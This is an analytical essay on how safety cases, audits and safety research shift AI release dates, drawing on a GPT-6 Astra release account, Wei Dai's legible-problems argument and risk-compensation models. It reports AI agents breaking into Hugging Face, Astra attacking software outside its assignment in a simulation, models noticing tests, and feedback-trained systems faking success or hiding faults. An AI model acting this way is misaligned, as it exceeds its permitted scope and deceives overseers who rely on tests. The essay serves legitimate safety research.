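# Credible safety assurance and the pace of AI deployment

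## How a safety claim can change the date of a release

Safety assurance is the evidence, argument and checking meant to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is routine in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Companies that build large AI models have begun to do something similar. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, write up the results and invite outsiders to check some of them.

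Safety assurance can delay a release, because tests expose faults that need repair. It can also bring a release forward by persuading the people in charge that the faults are gone. The public may then get a useful product sooner, or a dangerous one if those people are wrong or if most of the harm from a failure would fall on others.

### Claims, cases and certificates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It has to explain why the evidence is enough, so test results or a list of good practices the developer followed are not a safety case on their own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. Its sketch of a safety case for an AI model defines "safe enough" numerically, as at most a one in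 ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more.

In an audit, someone from outside the team responsible checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria. A certificate is a formal statement by a body with recognised standing that a product, process or organisation meets a set of requirements, so it can be no better than those requirements. A licence goes further and gives permission. Buhl and colleagues describe how, in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it lets anyone build or operate the plant or line.

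Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company (internal deployment) or with customers and the public (external deployment). A model can therefore do harm before its release date.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will almost never help a stranger break into a computer. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Managers may believe it because the tests went well, or because they want to launch on schedule. It is credible if a competent sceptic with access to the evidence would have good reason to believe it. A true claim is not credible if its only support is the company's word, and a claim backed by honest, careful evidence is occasionally false. Decision-makers set the release date according to what they believe, even though the harm that follows depends on whether the claim is true.

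### One release decision, from the tests to the launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, set the rules for that decision. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for such a model even during development.

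On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level and disclosed that the company had delayed parts of development and release over several weeks. Importantly for the launch, OpenAI also said it now believed that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

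The company's own testers know more about the model than anyone else at this stage. They can run it with its safeguards switched off, read its raw reasoning and repeat tests at will. But their employer has the most to gain from a launch, in sales and in standing against its rivals. Their knowledge is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may draw out more later. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know of the break-in for a week.

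Outside testers know less about the model than the company does, but they can test for things the company did not think of. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that placed a tempting forbidden target beside a very hard hacking exercise. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a different simulation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs of that simulation when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this had affected the result.

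Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. It found little misbehaviour, but judged that the low counts were not substantial evidence in either direction because 41 and 51 per cent of Astra's samples in the two reported settings contained remarks about being under test. Under OpenAI's rules, neither government institutes nor private testers have a vote, though both benefit from such work. An institute learns early about a dangerous ability, while a private tester gains experience and reputation, and presumably would like to be invited back.

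OpenAI put the safety argument in an internal Safeguards Report and withheld parts of it from the public because they could help attackers. The governance framework requires a written justification for accepting any remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so the company's documents serve at least part of the purpose of a safety case. The report went to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's safety leaders. The group can support a launch or, as OpenAI explained when it revised the policy, ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and OpenAI has said that leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations, so the committee gets at least some of its information from the leaders it oversees.

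OpenAI informed the public last, publishing its verdict on 1 September and most of the supporting evidence at the launch two days later. Among the unfavourable evidence was a finding that Astra's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, was less useful for catching misconduct than its predecessor's. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the report's account of its limits, adding that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

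OpenAI released Astra in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Safety work can change the date of one stage without changing the others.

### When an earlier release is better, and when it is worse

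A hypothetical company makes an AI agent that pays the wages and bills of small firms. It can launch now or spend ten more months on testing and repair, which in this simplified example would remove all risk of disaster. Launching now would bring the company £20 million in extra profit and save its customers £30 million. But a single serious fault could misdirect payments for every customer at once. That would cost £1 billion, of which the company would bear £100 million and other people the rest.

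Let *p* be the chance of that disaster during the ten months. Compared with waiting, and in millions of pounds, launching now is worth on average

- 20 − 100*p* to the company;
- 50 − 1,000*p* to society as a whole, company included.

So the company gains from an early launch whenever *p* is below 20 per cent, and society gains only when *p* is below 5 per cent. Before any safety work, *p* is 30 per cent and the company would lose £10 million on average by launching, so it waits. The table shows what may happen once safety work begins.

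| Situation | True risk | Risk the company believes in | Company's choice | Society's average gain over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 30% | 30% | Waits | £0 |
| Work that only seems to succeed | 30% | 2% | Launches | −£250 million |
| Work that partly succeeds | 10% | 10% | Launches | −£50 million |
| Work that succeeds | 2% | 2% | Launches | +£30 million |
| Work that succeeds, after which the company drops a precaution | 6% | 6% | Launches | £0 |

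Safety work that only seems to succeed produces false confidence, the belief that a system is safer than it is. The company expects to make £18 million but stands to lose £10 million. Better information would change its decision, which is what distinguishes this route. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that the error can spread beyond one product. A whole society may conclude that AI is safe because some methods work on today's models, although the same methods would fail on more capable ones. Critics make the same complaint about safety cases, saying that an adequate one is so hard to write and review that the document mainly serves to reassure people.

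Safety work that partly succeeds leads into the dangerous valley, the range in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for society to gain. Here the range is 5 to 20 per cent. The company estimates the risk correctly but launches anyway, because others would bear nine-tenths of the damage. Better evidence would not change its decision. A licence requirement might, as might a law that made the company pay for more of the damage. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a developer can also enter the valley unknowingly, in which case it both misjudges the risk and bears too little of the damage.

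Risk compensation is taking more risk because a system has become safer, or seems to have. It is a behaviour, while false confidence is a belief and the dangerous valley is a range of risk, so one launch can involve all three. The launch at 10 per cent is an example of risk compensation, since the company would have waited at 30 per cent. The last row of the table shows another. After safety work cuts the risk to 2 per cent, the company dismisses the clerks who were to approve large payments. This raises profit by £10 million and the risk to 6 per cent, so the company's average gain is £24 million instead of £18 million. Society gains nothing, even though the risk is still a fifth of what it was at the start.

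Releasing early is still the right response to a real fall in risk. At 2 per cent, with the clerks in place, waiting another ten months would cost society £30 million on average. But if nobody could recover from the disaster, many people would refuse even a small chance of it, even when the average favoured release.

Three things can delay a release, and the same calculation applies to each. First, a test may reveal danger. A company that believes the risk is 10 per cent and learns that it is 30 per cent will wait voluntarily, sparing society an average loss of £250 million. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra is an example. Second, a rule may require evidence that takes time to gather, such as ten months of trial records. That delay saves society £50 million if the true risk is 10 per cent but costs it £30 million if the true risk is 2 per cent, and the regulator who writes the rule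 usually cannot know which is true. Third, a reviewer may find a flaw in the safety argument and send it back. Reviewers can also object mistakenly, which delays the release as much as a valid objection would.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody knows *p* precisely for a real product, and nobody can observe the launch that would have happened without the safety work, so all evidence on how safety work affects release dates is indirect.

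Argument can establish that a safety claim could change a release date in a particular way, and what that effect depends on. The example of the bill-paying agent shows that a well-informed company may harm the public by launching early, but not how often companies do so. With a mathematical model, researchers can state the conditions exactly and see assumptions that are easy to miss in prose. The model's conclusions hold for companies that behave as its equations describe.

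Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, because the researcher changes how safe an activity is for some people but not others, then watches what they do. But volunteers playing for small stakes may not behave like a board with billions at risk. Statistics on road accidents or drug approvals come from decisions with real stakes, but other things tend to change along with the safety measure, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

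An accident inquiry with legal powers can obtain internal documents and question witnesses, so it can sometimes establish what managers believed and why. But it examines only systems that failed, so it cannot show how many similar safety cases were sound. An outside review tests a particular claim while it still matters, but only within the access and time the company allows. In three days, Apollo found some misconduct in Astra but did not have enough time to vouch for the model.

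The record of AI releases is the most direct evidence on this question, but also the thinnest. It covers a handful of companies, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Astra shows how hard the record is to interpret. OpenAI reports that strengthening the model's safeguards delayed its release by several weeks. But OpenAI's own rules forbade launching a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so the same work also made the September release possible.

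## The argument that safety work brings deployment forward

Solving a safety problem can increase danger even when the solution works, according to an argument that the computer engineer Wei Dai published in November 2025 under the title *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He separates legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure to them, hard to follow or in a blind spot that many people share. He grants that this is really a matter of degree. His argument has four premises:

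1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a problem they understand looks unsolved to them.
2. Solving that problem removes their reason to hold back, so deployment comes sooner.
3. Illegible problems give leaders no reason to hold back, and some of these problems remain unsolved.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.

Dai concludes that, for anyone mainly worried about existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future), work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value". This conclusion also assumes that the lost time does more harm than solving the problem prevents. That is plausible if an illegible problem could cause a catastrophe by itself, but much less plausible if the illegible problems are minor.

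According to this argument, leaders may be right about the problem they solved but still have false confidence in the system as a whole, because they assume the problems they know about are the only ones.

When readers asked for examples, Dai named some legible problems that hold up releases at most AI companies, such as a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants humanity to go extinct. He was reluctant to name illegible ones because most people would not understand an example or would dismiss it, but a few days later he listed some in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that AI may put people in situations so unfamiliar that their moral judgement stops working. Another is that much of human morality may be a by-product of competition for status, in which case an AI that followed it faithfully could do frightening things.

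Dai ranks making an illegible problem legible above working directly on either kind of problem. A made-up case shows why. A company will solve a legible problem in five years and then launch. Other researchers will solve an illegible problem in four to ten years, with every date in that range equally likely, so they have a one in six chance of finishing before the launch. If outsiders help with the legible problem and the company launches after three years, that chance falls to zero. But if someone gets the company to understand the illegible problem, it will wait for both solutions, however long they take. Even one in six is too optimistic, because a company has little reason to adopt a solution to a problem it does not recognise. This is why Dai claims that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

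Work on a problem can therefore turn from helpful to harmful once the problem becomes legible, if other problems remain illegible. Dai advises researchers to move on when that happens. He applies the same reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI mainly by arguing that such systems would escape human control. If someone found a convincing way to control them, the public would see no further reason to wait, even though the other dangers remained.

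He also suggests, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, that it may do more good to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see. That advice is hard to act on, because there will always be unseen problems, and a leader who accepted it would need some other rule for when to stop waiting and deploy.

### Four ways alignment work can backfire

Guest and colleagues wrote about a related topic two years earlier, for governments and foundations that might fund alignment research. They define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. They describe four ways alignment research could increase large-scale risk, roughly in order of how much harm they expect from each, though they did not attempt a rigorous ranking.

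| Problem | How alignment work could raise the risk | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | It speeds up AI's abilities more than it improves the safeguards | Fund work that mainly reduces risk; have outside experts criticise proposals; share some findings only with people working on safeguards |
| False sense of security | It makes one system, or AI in general, look safer than it is | Outside auditors; plain statements about whether a method will work on more capable systems; the means to restrict or withdraw a released model |
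| Dangerous valley | It makes release worthwhile for the developer before it is worthwhile for society | Licences; tight security, so that fewer actors can release a dangerous model |
| Bad principal | It makes AI more useful to someone who means harm | Control over large computing clusters; limits on publishing the most powerful models; criminal penalties |

The relative progress problem arises whether or not anyone decides to hold back. A model that does what people want is easier to sell, and the developer can spend the money on a more powerful one. It is also more useful to AI researchers. Studies of how models work internally may help to detect deception, but they have also given engineers ideas for better designs. Even warnings can speed up AI development, since worry about large-scale risks was part of the reason people founded Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

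Guest and colleagues illustrate false security with an example close to Dai's argument. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened some of its users. Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this with existing training methods. *Safeguarding the safeguards* raises the possibility that the world was better off because Microsoft didn't. The methods might have failed on more capable systems, whereas the chatbot's behaviour alerted many people to the alignment problem and did little harm.

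Dai asked his readers whether anyone had made his argument before. Guest and colleagues had come close to making it in a footnote. They imagine that a developer has trained a language model not to explain how terrorists could use viruses, but the model would still explain how to use other pathogens. The people deciding on deployment do not realise that this danger remains, so they feel safe.

The two works nevertheless reach different conclusions. Guest and colleagues call alignment efforts "extremely valuable" and expect that funders can avoid or sufficiently reduce the harms they describe. Most of their remedies change how other people use the research rather than the research itself. A licence can stop a launch in the dangerous valley, but it helps less with illegible problems, because by definition policymakers don't understand those either. An auditor helps only if they understand something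 the company's leaders do not, and the power to withdraw a model helps only if the problem becomes apparent in time to act.

### When only cautious companies adopt a safeguard

Another argument is that safety research can put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Suppose researchers show that AI models need a further safeguard, but no law requires it. Cautious companies adopt it. They spend computing power on extra tests, retrain the models that fail and turn down some profitable contracts. Reckless companies do none of this and pull ahead. Their stronger models attract more investment and help build the next generation, so the gap widens. The leading company is then likely to be more reckless than it would have been without the research. People who hold this view want governments to require the safeguard for all companies, and want some of the money and talent in safety research to move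 into policy work.

The argument's weakest step is the claim that caution slows a company down. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, and even a reckless company will adopt those. Customers also pay for reliability. So the argument applies only to safeguards that cost a company more than they bring in. Whether it applies to a particular safeguard depends on how much computing power and staff time the safeguard uses, how many sales it prevents, and whether rivals that go without it gain an advantage.

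This argument also complicates Dai's advice. In his account, making a problem legible is valuable because leaders who understand it will wait. If only the cautious ones wait, explaining the problem holds back the companies most likely to handle it well. His advice is therefore stronger where a government can stop every company at once than where each company decides alone.

### Do leaders wait for problems they can see?

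Several people who replied to Dai's essay doubted that leaders hold back at all. One called the belief that they do the "halt assumption" and said that alignment is plainly unsolved, yet nobody in charge has halted AI development. The same commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown that it carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Others thought that people with the wrong incentives can fail to notice a problem that is easy to understand, or pointed to the software industry's habit of releasing early and letting users find the faults.

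Dai replied that his argument survives if one replaces "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". With that change the logic holds, but the argument applies to far fewer problems. Solving a problem that was never going to delay a release makes the product safer without bringing the release forward.

The case that prompted the essay may be an example of this. Dai had felt uneasy on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that a mediocre model spec, the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, was very unlikely to slow the company down. Without Carlsmith's help, the commenter argued, the spec would be worse and dangerously capable AI would arrive just as fast.

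The objection counts against Dai's remedy as much as against his warning. If leaders deploy regardless of what they know, solving legible problems does not hasten deployment and explaining illegible ones does not delay it. However, OpenAI's weeks of delay over Astra show that at least one company held back because of a danger it understood, under a policy it had already written. But occasional delays are not enough for Dai's argument, which requires companies to wait for a particular solution and to launch sooner because it arrived sooner. The record of releases and pauses can partly confirm or refute this.

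### The dispute over training on human feedback

Dai suspected that others had come close to his argument when they debated reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work. The method became part of ChatGPT, and critics accused those researchers of hastening the AI race.

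Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it had sped AI up only slightly, because others would soon have developed the method and companies could meanwhile have trained models to imitate good answers, with nearly the same commercial result.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success more to its simple chat interface, its easy availability and a stronger underlying model.

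The two disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka was counting all spending on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that total by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building such systems and gave some weight to a much larger effect on the race. Neither had data to settle the matter. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to human feedback.

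Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided some evidence. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations, without human feedback. If so, the nearest substitute for human feedback had produced something too erratic to sell, which counts against Christiano. But Bing could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to provoke it, so its training may not fully explain its behavior. A fair test would train one copy of a model on human feedback and another only on good examples, then offer both to similar customers. Estimating how much time the early researchers saved would also require knowing when an unconnected team would have developed the method. Habryka could name only Anthropic as another company with its own system for training on human feedback, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

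Extra work on a problem that somebody else was about to solve does little to hasten deployment or improve safety. Defenders of safety research also argue that its side effects are small because few people do it. Suppose ten people are building more capable AI for every one working on safety. Even if all the safety researchers switched to building more capable AI, development would go less than 10 per cent faster, so the side effects of their present work must be smaller still. This is a fair answer to the complaint about relative progress, but a weaker one to Dai, because a single missing safeguard can hold up a product that thousands of engineers have finished. The few people who supply that safeguard then have an effect out of proportion to their number.

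### Whether legible problems have to come first

Christiano argues that his research is useful because hard alignment problems are difficult to study before someone has solved the easy ones. He argues that few people will work on the failings of a method nobody has tried, and that researchers who have never made a simple method work are poor judges of whether a complicated one could. Several more ambitious proposals also use many of the same techniques, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

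Dai accepts that this could justify work on a legible problem. Learning to align present models, for example, might be worthwhile if it is a necessary step towards aligning systems far more capable than their human supervisors. He would then ask whether some less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

Christiano himself raised a better objection in the comments. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but the models had to be about a hundred times larger than he thought. Researchers could therefore have left human feedback to others and spent those years on approaches that suited smaller models. To settle whether the early work was a prerequisite, one would have to check which of the best later results on supervising very capable systems depended on it.

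The value of the lost time is also disputed. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems, because only then can they observe the failures that matter. He adds that slow progress now may lead to a more abrupt jump later, once people realise what the technology can do. A commenter on Dai's essay likewise thought the most valuable time for safety research comes just before AI becomes dangerously capable. If they are right, losing a year early does less harm than losing one late, and the harm from an early release depends on whether it shortens that final period or only the time before it. Dai's argument assumes that the lost time would have been useful, and Christiano does not specify which weeks he means when he estimates a loss of a few weeks.

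### Problems that come into view

Some work on legible problems delays deployment because it fails. One example, from a reply to Dai's essay, is security research on chatbots. If every new defence against misuse breaks and every new attack succeeds, the results support more caution. Dai would presumably welcome this, since it makes a danger easier to understand. But it means he can't base his advice on the subject of the research alone. People who set out to fix a known fault may instead show that nobody can fix it, and they often can't tell in advance which will happen. Counting the completed projects that gave a company reason to launch and those that gave it reason to wait would show which effect is more common.

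Other researchers agree with Dai's reasoning and believe they already follow it. A commenter pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research. As the commenter understands it, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies do not yet recognise but will by the time they are about to deploy the most powerful systems, so that a solution is ready when they want one. If so, he differs from Dai mainly in his forecast of which problems will become obvious. Many technical researchers expect the important problems to become obvious as AI becomes more capable, but Dai doubts that the philosophical ones will.

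Early solutions help under one of these forecasts and do harm under the other. If every serious problem appears before deployment, having solutions ready saves time and has little downside. But if some don't appear before deployment, having solutions to the others removes the last obstacles to a launch that should have been delayed.

Leaders may also overlook some problems because those problems do not matter much. The commenter who named the halt assumption worried that the essay would draw scarce talent away from urgent work and into navel-gazing, and suggested that most philosophical questions could wait until after very capable AI arrives, provided the AI let people correct it. Dai's worry about human morality applies here, because someone would have to decide when to correct the AI and in what direction.

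History could help researchers choose between the forecasts. They could take the safety problems that specialists were discussing ten or twenty years ago and count how many later proved serious, and how many of the serious ones company leaders understood in time. Dai reports, without giving a count, that some problems on his list have become more legible over the years, while many important groups still do not understand others.

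### Withholding a good change

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was suspicious of the form of Dai's argument. In his reply to the essay, he described a familiar pattern in which someone opposes a plainly good change because other people will respond to it badly. The standard answer, which Wentworth did not fully endorse, is that "good things are good" and that one should deal with the bad response directly. Christiano made a similar complaint when he compared avoiding useful alignment work to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

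Dai replied that people who build more capable AI could say the same thing, since their work also does harm only if somebody deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth saw a difference of degree, because building a dangerous system creates the danger whether or not others then behave foolishly. Dai countered with the case of a theoretical advance that makes dangerous systems easier to build but isn't itself a dangerous system.

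Wentworth's principle is a sensible presumption, but it cannot refute Dai's argument. The company with the bill-paying agent in the previous section launched it because safety work had partly succeeded, and the public was worse off by £50 million on average. But a law could have stopped that launch without giving up the safety work. There is no need to withhold a good change if a government or a board can control the bad response to it. Otherwise, the decision depends on how large and predictable the response is compared with the direct benefit, which has to be measured case by case.

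### Fixes that make illegible problems worse

Wentworth thought that the methods people use to make progress on legible problems often make the illegible problems worse. His main example was training on human feedback. He was not much concerned that progress on legible problems gives people unfounded confidence.

This could happen, for instance, because a method that rewards approval rewards whatever looks good to the judge. Guest and colleagues recall an early experiment in which researchers used human feedback to teach a robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, and only appeared to hold it. A much more capable model might learn to conceal any fault that its judges would mark down. Its visible misbehaviour would then decrease while its concealed misbehaviour stayed the same or grew. This is worse than what Dai describes, because the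 remaining problem gets harder as well as more urgent. It could also happen even if no leader delayed a launch.

Christiano had already replied to the charge that human feedback covers problems up. He argued that researchers can still train models without it, or let a weak judge do the training and a stronger one check the results. He thought the method was one of the best ways to produce realistic cases of a model misleading its judges, which researchers need in order to study the problem. He also thought it unlikely that leaving simple faults in place would force anyone to look for deeper solutions, because companies would patch them later with the same method or a cruder one. The same objection applies to the Bing example, since the publicity may have done some good but Microsoft still had strong reasons to fix the chatbot.

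Christiano's defence shows that researchers can study the concealed faults. Wentworth's charge is about what the training does to models that companies deploy, and an experiment could test it. Researchers would train copies of one model by different methods until they were equally useful, then have hurried non-experts look for faults in the copies' work. Experts with plenty of time would then check the same work. If human feedback reduced the number of faults the non-experts found but not the number the experts found, Wentworth would be right about that method.

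## Mathematical models of safety work and risk-taking

Risk compensation may cancel some, all or more than all of the benefit of safety work. Several researchers have built mathematical models to work out which to expect from AI developers. Most of the numbers in these models are guesses, so the models can't show how large the effect is, but they can show what it depends on.

### One developer without rivals

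The simplest model comes from *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, a company deploys an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The company then chooses *C*, how capable the system is and how widely to deploy it. If *C* = 0, survival is certain. Otherwise the probability of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), which decreases with *C* and increases with *S*.

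A catastrophe is worth zero to the company. Survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. The company therefore chooses *C* to maximise

(*C* + *k*) · exp(−*C*/*S*).

Increasing capability raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the second at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The company does best when these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, it deploys nothing dangerous. Substituting *C* = *S* − *k* into the survival formula gives exp(−1 + *k*/*S*), which falls as *S* rises whenever *k* is positive.

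The table shows a made-up case in which *k* is 1 for the company and 5 for the public, because the public gains as much from a safe system as the company does but has more to lose. Capability stops at 3 because anything beyond that would cost the company more than it brought in.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival | Average value to the company | Average value to the public |
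|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 74% | 3.0 | 5.9 |

As safety work (*S*) rises from 1 to 4, the probability of survival falls from 1 to less than one half. The company is still acting in its own interest, since its average outcome improves at every step. Beyond 4, it has no more capability to add, so further safety work only makes the system safer and survival rises again, forming a U-shaped curve. The public remains worse off than at the start until *S* reaches about 6.4, so the dangerous valley in this example runs from 1 to 6.4.

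In this model, safety work lowers the risk that each unit of capability adds, so the company chooses more capability. When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, the company could double its capability and run the same risk as before. But its best choice under the formula is to double *C* + *k*, and because *k* stays at 1, *C* triples and the risk rises. If *k* were zero, *C* would exactly double, and the chance of survival would stay at 37 per cent regardless of the amount of safety work.

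The model does not include time, but it sets a threshold for release at *S* = *k*. The company in the table starts to deploy after four years if safety work accumulates by a quarter of a unit a year, and after two years if outsiders work twice as fast.

### Which assumptions make safety work backfire

One assumption is that the company can respond to safety work by increasing its capability. If it had already fixed its capability at 1, raising *S* from 2 to 4 would improve survival from 61 to 78 per cent. In practice a company needs time to build and deploy something more capable, and until it does, the safety work improves survival with no offsetting increase in risk.

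The result also depends on the company giving up a lot to be cautious. In the model, survival falls only while capability is below its ceiling. Aviation has been on both sides of this U-shaped curve. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from recklessness beyond saving a few minutes and making tickets slightly cheaper.

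A reader of the essay doubted that AI companies are holding back much. If they aren't, they can't take on much more risk in response to safety work, so the work is simply good. The author guessed that this was mostly true at the time but would change once developers could build systems with enormous promised benefits and a large risk. OpenAI's delay of several weeks over GPT-6 Astra suggests that even a company that holds back gives up fairly little.

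Of the model's assumptions, researchers can do most about the one that safety work helps at every level of capability. Suppose instead that a method raises survival at *C* = 1 from 61 to 90 per cent and does nothing for more capable systems. With *S* at 2, the company stays at *C* = 1, where its average outcome is now 1.8, because anything more capable would bring it at most 1.2. Survival therefore rises by the full 29 percentage points. For this reason the essay recommends, other things being equal, safety work on the systems that companies were going to deploy anyway.

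### When the developer overestimates its safety

So far the company has known the true risk. Suppose instead that *S* is really 2 but the company believes it is 4. It then chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 22 per cent. The company expects an average outcome of 1.9, but the true average is 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 it would have had by deploying nothing.

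False confidence also leads a company to release earlier. If it always believes it has done twice as much safety work as it really has, it starts to deploy when *S* passes 0.5, in half the time it would otherwise take.

However, this kind of overconfidence does not change whether extra safety work helps or harms. A company that always doubles the true figure runs more risk at every level of *S*, but its response to a further improvement follows the same pattern as before. The response becomes stronger only if the company overestimates how much each addition to safety work achieves. Reviewing a safety case therefore means checking the claimed effect of the newest safeguard as well as the overall estimate of risk.

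### Rivals who trade safety for performance

Competition gives a company another reason to use safety improvements to build more capable systems. Robert Trager and four colleagues describe this in the safety-performance tradeoff model, and Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager, has built an interactive version. In the model, a company can reach only a certain level of safety at each level of performance. A breakthrough in safety raises that limit, so a company that kept its performance the same would become safer. But its rivals have the breakthrough too, and if they all use it to build more powerful and riskier systems, they can cancel the entire gain in safety.

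Safety improves reliably only when companies are at the performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. Reckless companies are already at that boundary, so a small safety improvement helps most among companies that care little about safety. Among fairly careful companies, it may only make them less careful.

Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The one-developer model has no winner, but it also assumes that safety work helps at all levels. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a method that makes today's systems safer will also work on much stronger ones. If it won't, companies have less reason to build the stronger ones, and the improvement is more likely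 to reduce risk.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out a related model in equations. Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends *X* on performance and *Y* on safety, then

- its performance is *p* = *B* · *X*^β;
- its safety is *s* = *A* · *Y*^α / *p*^θ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the returns grow. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more powerful. A competitor avoids disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). If two competitors each have *s* = 9, each has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and the chance that both avoid it is 81 per cent. Each competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

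Suppose α and β are both one half and every competitor doubles both kinds of spending. Then *s* falls by 29 per cent if θ is 2 and rises by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. In general, cheaper computing power makes identical competitors less safe when θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked such results by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them.

They also consider a case where one competitor overestimates *A* and so thinks safety is easier to achieve than it is. They then ask which of the two a funder should help with half-price computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the overconfident competitor is badly wrong, the funder should help the cautious one. If the error is modest, helping the cautious one can reduce safety, even when everyone agrees which competitor is more careful, because its rival does less safety work to keep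 up.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of this work, Jensen adds that safety tends to be highest when one competitor has an overwhelming advantage and can be especially low when its lead is small. This work offers a reason why a laggard might launch before it is ready, but it does not predict launch dates.

### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a self-described preliminary draft, models two states competing to use a dangerous military technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level and decides to wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk of disaster.

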